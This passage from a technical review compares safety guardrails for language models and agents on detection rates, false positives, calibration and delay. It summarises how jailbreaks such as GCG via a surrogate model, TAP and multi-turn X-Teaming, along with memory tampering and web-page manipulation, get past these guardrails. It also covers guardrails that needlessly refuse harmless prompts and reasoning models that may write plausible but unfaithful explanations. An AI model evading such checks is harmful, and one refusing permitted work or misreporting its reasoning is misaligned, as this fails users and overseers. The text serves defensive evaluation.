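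The jailbreak results also probably come from an older, three-detector version of the system (our inference). Kang and Li say that the jailbreak test uses the same five-detector configuration as the main comparison, but all the results for R²-Guard and the max ensemble are identical to those in their preprint, which used three detectors. A max ensemble flags a text whenever any of its scores exceeds 0.5, so one that includes Aegis should detect at least as many requests as Aegis alone. The published ensemble detects 0.883 of the unaltered requests, while Aegis-Permissive alone detects 0.895. If we are right, the comparison between R²-Guard and the max ensemble is still fair, but the jailbreak resistance of the five-detector version is unknown.

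The tailored attack used GCG, which needs access to a model's internal workings. OpenAI's service doesn't provide that access, so Kang and Li trained a small Gemma model with two billion parameters to imitate R²-Guard and optimised the attack string on this copy. The string may exploit weaknesses of the copy that the full system doesn't share. A determined attacker could instead send many variants to the real guardrail and keep those that pass. The result of 0.973 shows that one attack transferred poorly, but it gives little evidence of how well R²-Guard would resist such an attacker.

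### Detection without a false positive rate

AdvBench contains only unsafe prompts, so a guardrail that flagged every text would score 1.000 on it. To judge the detection rates, a builder also needs the false positive rate at the same threshold of 0.5, which Kang and Li do not report.

The omission matters especially for R²-Guard because its direct rules raise scores, and many weak category scores can add up to a high one. Some of its advantage at 0.5 may come only from giving all texts, including safe ones, higher scores than the max ensemble does. The AUPRC results show that R²-Guard also ranks texts better, but not how much of the jailbreak advantage comes from better ranking.

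When unsafe messages are rare, even a modest false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than correct flags. Suppose a service handles 100,000 messages a day, of which 100 are unsafe. At a false positive rate of 5%, the guardrail would wrongly flag 4,995 messages a day and correctly flag at most 100 (our calculation). *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of adapting guardrails to local language, reports the false positive rate next to AUPRC because its developers had found in deployment that false alarms annoyed users and increased maintenance costs.

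Kang and Li could have used data they already had, by counting how many of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest scored above 0.5. Chatterji and colleagues used XSTest to measure both kinds of error for PL-Guard, another guardrail that applies probabilistic logic to a language model's judgements. With PL-Guard, the protected model gave harmful help on 0.5% of unsafe prompts and wrongly refused or limited its answer on 14.4% of safe ones. With a language model acting as judge, the rates were 6.0% and 5.2%, a trade-off that AUPRC would not have shown.

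A fair comparison of guardrails on jailbreaks would set each one's threshold so that all wrongly flag the same share of safe texts, say 1%, and then compare detection rates. The safe texts should include harmless requests on sensitive subjects, because a guardrail can easily recognize recipes and travel questions as safe.

### What a fuller test would measure

Wang and colleagues propose judging guardrails on security, efficiency and utility together. For security, they count attacks that get past the guardrail and, separately, attacks that end in a harmful answer. They measure efficiency by the added delay and extra memory used on the graphics card, and utility by the false positive rate on harmless requests, including 1,000 that merely sound toxic.

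The two security measures can differ widely. When Wang and colleagues used Llama Guard to check inputs, 46% of TAP prompts got past it, but only 14% led the protected model to give a fully harmful answer, compared with 13% without any guardrail. The model refused many of the prompts itself, and some rewritten prompts were probably no longer harmful. Measuring how often the model gives fully harmful answers with R²-Guard in place would show how much R²-Guard's low detection rate on TAP matters.

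Wang and colleagues also found that no guardrail was best on every measure. GuardReasoner, a model that reasons before it gives a verdict, allowed the fewest successful attacks on average when it checked inputs, but it was slow and used the most memory. One version of another guardrail, SelfDefend, wrongly flagged 22.1% of the harmless requests that sounded toxic. Kang and Li report R²-Guard's running time but not its memory use, which could be considerable because several of its detectors are separate models.

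R²-Guard's equations treat every detector score as a true probability, so calibration should be tested separately. Liu et al. measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. In their conference slides, they call an error above 10% poor. On prompts, the error averaged 28.5% for the first Llama Guard and 22.0% for Aegis-Permissive, mostly because of overconfidence. On harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, it rose to 68.1% and 59.4%, respectively.

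Liu et al. left out commercial moderation services because their scores "cannot be simply interpreted as probability". OpenAI's service and Perspective supply 17 of R²-Guard's 35 category scores (our count from the published rules). R²-Guard's good AUPRC results show that it can still rank texts well, but they don't show that its final score of 0.63 means a 63% chance that a text is unsafe.

Builders can correct part of the problem before the scores reach the rules. Temperature scaling uses labelled examples to work out how much more or less extreme a detector's probabilities should be. Contextual calibration needs no labelled examples. It measures a detector's bias on an input without content, such as a space, and then corrects for it. Liu et al. found that contextual calibration was generally better for prompts and temperature scaling was better for answers, but neither fully solved the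 problem. The final score still needs to be checked after recalibration, because overlapping detectors can distort it.

The test texts should also resemble the text the guardrail will receive in use. Many chatbots add retrieved documents to a user's question before answering. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) reports that adding these documents changed the verdicts of input guardrails in 3% to 24% of cases, and that most of the changes were from right to wrong. The test texts should include conversations too, because an attacker can spread a harmful request over several messages. Wang and colleagues tested guardrails against X-Teaming, an attack that adapts over several turns, and found that most let more than 90% of attempts succeed.

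## Choosing between written rules and other guardrail designs

R²-Guard uses trained classifiers to score the text and written rules to turn the scores into a verdict. Some other guardrails use one language model for both steps. Others also use written rules but differ in where the rules come from or what they check. The right choice depends largely on how often the policy changes and whether the guardrail has to judge text or actions.

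### When the policy gains a category

R²-Guard can handle a new category of harm without retraining its rule layer, as long as a detector for that category exists. Kang and Li tested it with four added categories, but they did not test the harder case of a harm that no detector covers.

Kang and Li sketch a way to notice unfamiliar content. The system would store typical features of each known category and of harmless text, and send anything far from all of them to a human reviewer. They did not test this, and they expect little need for it because laws and company policies usually list their categories in advance. But a listed category can still lack a classifier. For example, a streaming company may have a clear rule against helping people watch without paying but no classifier to detect violations.

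RSafe (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by reading the policy as text each time it runs. It is a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on about 10,000 public examples to reason through a list of forbidden categories and then answer "safe" or "unsafe". The default list has 18 categories, but an operator can replace it at any time, for example with a category for copyright violations, without retraining the model.

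Zheng and colleagues tested this on WildGuardTest, a dataset they had kept out of training. With its default categories, RSafe reached an F1 score of 0.772, the same as Llama Guard. Given the dataset's own categories, RSafe raised its score to 0.823. On the adversarial prompts alone, its score rose from 0.668 to 0.717.

That is a useful gain for the effort of writing a list. It is also close to a best case, because the policy in the instructions matched the one used to label the data. The scores cover all the categories together, probably including many that RSafe was trained on, so they are weak evidence of how well it would handle a wholly new one. Zheng and colleagues add that the method relies on operators knowing what they want to block and being able to describe it.

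R²-Guard is easy to extend to a category that already has a good detector, and it returns a score whose threshold the builder can adjust. The builder should recheck that threshold after each addition, because every new direct rule raises scores slightly. RSafe returns only a verdict, which leaves less to adjust, but it is the better starting point when no classifier exists for the category and the builder has no labelled examples to train one.

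### Rules or written-out reasoning

RSafe is one of several guardrails that write out their reasoning before classifying content. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) built another, *GuardReasoner*. They gave GPT-4o about 127,000 labelled examples, had it write the steps that lead to each label, and trained Llama models of three sizes on the results. A second round of training focused on hard cases, where the model's repeated attempts had produced both right and wrong answers.

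The largest GuardReasoner, with eight billion parameters, averaged an F1 score of 84.1% over three tasks: detecting harmful prompts, harmful answers and refusals. Llama Guard 3, which has the same base model, averaged 63.3%. To see what the reasoning contributed, Liu and colleagues also trained a model without it on the same source datasets. That model scored 66.1% on harmful prompts, compared with 81.1% for GuardReasoner, but on harmful answers the scores were 79.8% and 81.0%.

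RSafe's results are just as uneven. Removing the reasoning step lowers its F1 score on XSTest from 0.816 to 0.474 but raises it slightly on the OpenAI moderation dataset, from 0.764 to 0.780. A builder should therefore also test a reasoning guardrail with the reasoning switched off, because the extra text may not improve detection on some traffic.

Liu and colleagues also compared GuardReasoner with R²-Guard's published AUPRC results. GuardReasoner led by 0.911 to 0.830 on BeaverTails and by 0.941 to 0.882 on XSTest. The 0.882 comes from the R²-Guard preprint. The final version reports 0.916, which reduces the lead from 0.059 to 0.025. The two XSTest scores may also be based on different texts, because Liu and colleagues use a version made up of model answers elsewhere in their tests. On BeaverTails, GuardReasoner had the advantage of training on about 27,000 examples from the same source.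 The comparison is too loose to establish which system ranks texts better, but it shows that one model of moderate size can compete with a system that needs five detectors, two of them outside services.

#### Delay

Reasoning takes time because the model has to write it out. GuardReasoner produces about 260 tokens (word fragments) per query, compared with 17 for the version without reasoning, and the average time rises from 13.9 to 35.8 milliseconds on one NVIDIA H100 graphics card. This time can't be compared directly with R²-Guard's 1.35 seconds because the two figures measure different things. Writing 260 tokens in 35.8 milliseconds means more than 7,000 tokens a second (our calculation), which is plausible only if the card handles many queries at once. A single user would wait considerably longer. Kang and Li also timed R²-Guard on an older, slower card, so a builder who cares about delay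 has to time both systems on the same machine under the expected load.

Almost all of R²-Guard's delay comes from its detectors, and more rules add little delay as long as the groups of linked categories stay small.

#### What an auditor can check

With R²-Guard, an auditor can read all 52 rules, look up the category scores for a disputed text and recompute the verdict. But the calculation doesn't show why a detector gave the text 0.42 for self-harm intent. If the detector misclassified a joke, the calculation will still be correct given that score, and it won't show the error.

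A written explanation can point to the words that caused concern, which makes it more useful to a human reviewer, but it is weaker evidence of how the model reached its verdict. GPT-4o wrote GuardReasoner's training explanations after seeing the correct labels, and RSafe's training rewards the right format and answer without checking the reasoning steps. Either model could learn to write a plausible argument for a verdict it reached in some other way.

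A guardrail's explanations can also influence the people who check its verdicts. Liu and colleagues asked three annotators to relabel a sample of cases in which GuardReasoner disagreed with the original labels, showing them the model's verdict and explanation. After the corrections, GuardReasoner's F1 score on harmful prompts rose from 81.1% to 89.9%. Some of the original labels were no doubt wrong, but the annotators reviewed only cases that counted against GuardReasoner, so any change could only raise its score. Reading its explanation first may also have swayed them. An auditor should judge the text before reading the explanation.

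#### More reasoning and retrieved documents

Longer reasoning does little to stop guardrails from changing their verdict on a text when retrieved documents accompany it. The October 2025 study *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* used gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model, as a guardrail and raised its reasoning effort from low to high. The share of changed verdicts fell by only about 0.5 percentage points for inputs and 1.5 for outputs. The smaller gpt-oss-20B ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict in about a fifth of cases.

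An instruction to ignore the documents reduced the number of changes for several models, but for four of the five input guardrails it increased the share of changes that went from right to wrong. The tests used general instructions and general reasoning, so a guardrail trained on texts with retrieved documents might do better.

R²-Guard's rules offer no obvious protection here, because they work only on the detectors' scores. A simpler precaution is to have the guardrail check the user's question before the chatbot adds any documents, and to screen the documents separately.

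### Rules for what an agent does

An AI agent can do harm without writing anything offensive, for example by deleting a customer's files or publishing a private address. Whether such an action is allowed often depends on what happened earlier. R²-Guard cannot express rules about the order of events, such as "delete a repository only after the user has confirmed."

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) adapts the rule circuits to this problem. Like R²-Guard, it uses weighted rules, but it derives them from policy documents such as the EU AI Act or a company handbook. GPT-4o extracts individual policies with their definitions and scope, then translates them into linear temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "until". Further passes split vague rules into checkable ones and merge duplicates. Human experts may correct the result, but the method doesn't require it.

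ShieldAgent groups its rules by action. When an agent is about to delete something, ShieldAgent retrieves only the rules on deletion and checks which of their conditions hold. It can do this by searching the agent's history, asking a smaller model yes-or-no questions or calling a moderation service. It then marks each condition true or false, so at this stage it loses the uncertainty that R²-Guard would keep as a probability, such as 0.6.

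The last step compares two possible worlds, one in which the agent acts and one in which it doesn't. ShieldAgent allows the action if the first world is at least as probable as the second, subject to a margin that the user sets. Chen and colleagues chose this comparison because the probability of a single world is unstable, and a fixed threshold on it could cause many false positives.

Suppose the rule that the user must confirm deletions has a weight of 3. If the user has not confirmed, deleting breaks the rule and the world with the deletion is about 20 times less probable than the world without it, so ShieldAgent blocks the deletion. If the user has confirmed, both worlds satisfy the rule and are equally probable (our calculation).

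Doing nothing satisfies every rule that only restricts an action, so under such rules acting can at best tie with doing nothing. Chen and colleagues suggest a higher margin where safety is more critical, but under these rules any margin above zero would block every action, including the permitted ones (our calculation). For a policy of this kind, zero is therefore both the margin to start with and the highest usable value.

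Chen and colleagues tested the system on a new benchmark of web agents that they had attacked in two ways, by tampering with the agent's memory and by manipulating the web pages it visits. These are the averages over both kinds of attack (our calculation):

| Guardrail | Accuracy | False positive rate | Violated rules found | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, given the whole policy at once | 74.6% | 7.1% | 31.5% | 6.5 |
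| GPT-4o, asked about each rule in turn | 81.8% | 16.6% | 72.0% | 77.7 |
| GuardAgent, an earlier guardrail for agents | 83.1% | 12.5% | 63.0% | 60.5 |
| ShieldAgent | 91.1% | 4.8% | 90.1% | 32.5 |

The second row shows why weighing rules together is attractive. The guardrail in that row blocks as soon as it finds one violation, so a single misjudged rule can cause a false alarm. ShieldAgent's much lower false-alarm rate may come partly from its weights and partly from its tools and specially trained models, but this comparison does not separate their effects.

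ShieldAgent's reported advantage is 11.3% in its paper's abstract but 10.2% in the results text. Both figures match relative gains over asking about each rule in turn, with 11.3% covering all attacks and 10.2% covering only attacks on the agent's memory. ShieldAgent is 8 percentage points more accurate than GuardAgent, the most accurate alternative (our calculation).

When ShieldAgent supervised an agent working on GitLab, a site for managing software projects, the share of successful tasks that complied with the policy rose from 22.8% to 50.7%, so about half still broke a rule. Chen and colleagues designed the benchmark's attacks to violate policies that GPT-4o had extracted, so the benchmark can't be used to find policies that GPT-4o missed. Someone who knows the original documents should compare them with the finished rules.

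ShieldAgent takes more than 30 seconds per sample, so it suits tasks in which a mistake would have serious consequences and a quick reply isn't needed. R²-Guard's simpler rules are a better fit for ordinary chat messages, where the order of events rarely matters.

*GuardAD* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) applies weighted rules over time to driving as well. It supervises language models that choose a car's next action from camera images. The rules use the last four time steps, so they can detect that a cyclist is getting closer. If the chosen action violates a rule, GuardAD describes that rule in words and prompts the model to choose again.

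On a benchmark of accident scenes, GuardAD cut the average accident rate of three driving models from about 69% to 37%, while SafeAuto, an earlier method with fixed traffic rules, cut it by about 11 percentage points. GPT-4o judged from the models' answers whether an accident would follow, so the rates are not based on real or simulated crashes. Asking the model again could also work for a chatbot, which could rewrite an answer that its guardrail would otherwise block.

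### One strong rule or many weak ones

PL-Guard, by Chatterji and colleagues, rewrites answers. It uses written rules for text but avoids the build-up of weak scores that can push R²-Guard past its threshold. A language model first drafts an answer. The guardrail then prompts the model to judge whether statements such as "the request is harmful" or "the response refuses" are true, and uses the relative probabilities of "True" and "False" as scores. It applies the rules to these scores in ProbLog, a programming language for probabilistic logic.

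Some of PL-Guard's rules describe harmful help and others describe needless refusals. PL-Guard acts if the strongest rule of either kind exceeds 0.5, with safety taking priority. In one published example, the model had refused to answer the harmless question of how to blow up a balloon. The statement that the response refuses scored 0.867, and the statement that the context is benign scored 0.621. Their product is about 0.54, so PL-Guard instructed the model to answer. R²-Guard has no rule that could clear a harmless text in this way.

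PL-Guard acts on the strongest rule, so it can miss harm that several rules each moderately indicate. If ten independent rules each have a probability of 0.1, there is a 65% chance that at least one applies. PL-Guard ignores them, which is reasonable, but it also ignores three independent rules at 0.45, where the chance is 83% (our calculations). The method suits a policy whose rules each describe a complete violation better than one where harm tends to show up as several moderate signs.

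On XSTest, Chatterji and colleagues compared PL-Guard with three alternatives that use the same Phi-3 model:

| Method | Harmful help on unsafe prompts | Needless refusals or limits on safe prompts | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 22.0% | 2.0% | 12.3 |
| Policy added to the prompt | 0.0% | 33.2% | 14.8 |
| Language model as judge | 6.0% | 5.2% | 33.4 |
| PL-Guard | 0.5% | 14.4% | 30.4 |

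By our calculation, PL-Guard gave harmful help on 1 prompt, compared with 12 for the judge, but it failed users on 36 harmless prompts, compared with 13. That tradeoff might be acceptable for a service that handles questions about weapons or poisons, but probably not for a general writing assistant. The figures come from a single dataset, and another language model labeled which answers were failures.

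More detailed rules helped up to a point. With 4 statements to check, PL-Guard gave harmful help on 2.0% of unsafe prompts and failed to help 16.4% of harmless users. With 16 statements, the rates fell to 0.5% and 14.4%. Going to 24 statements increased the time per prompt without changing either rate. Chatterji and colleagues wrote these policies by hand with help from GPT-5.5, so the test doesn't show how well a language model would translate a policy unaided.

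PL-Guard's scoring method could also help a builder who prefers R²-Guard's rules but lacks a detector for a new category. The builder could ask a language model "Does this text help someone watch without paying?" and use the probability of "True" as the category score. Chatterji and colleagues warn that such probabilities are not calibrated, so the builder would still need some labelled texts to correct them before connecting them to the rules.
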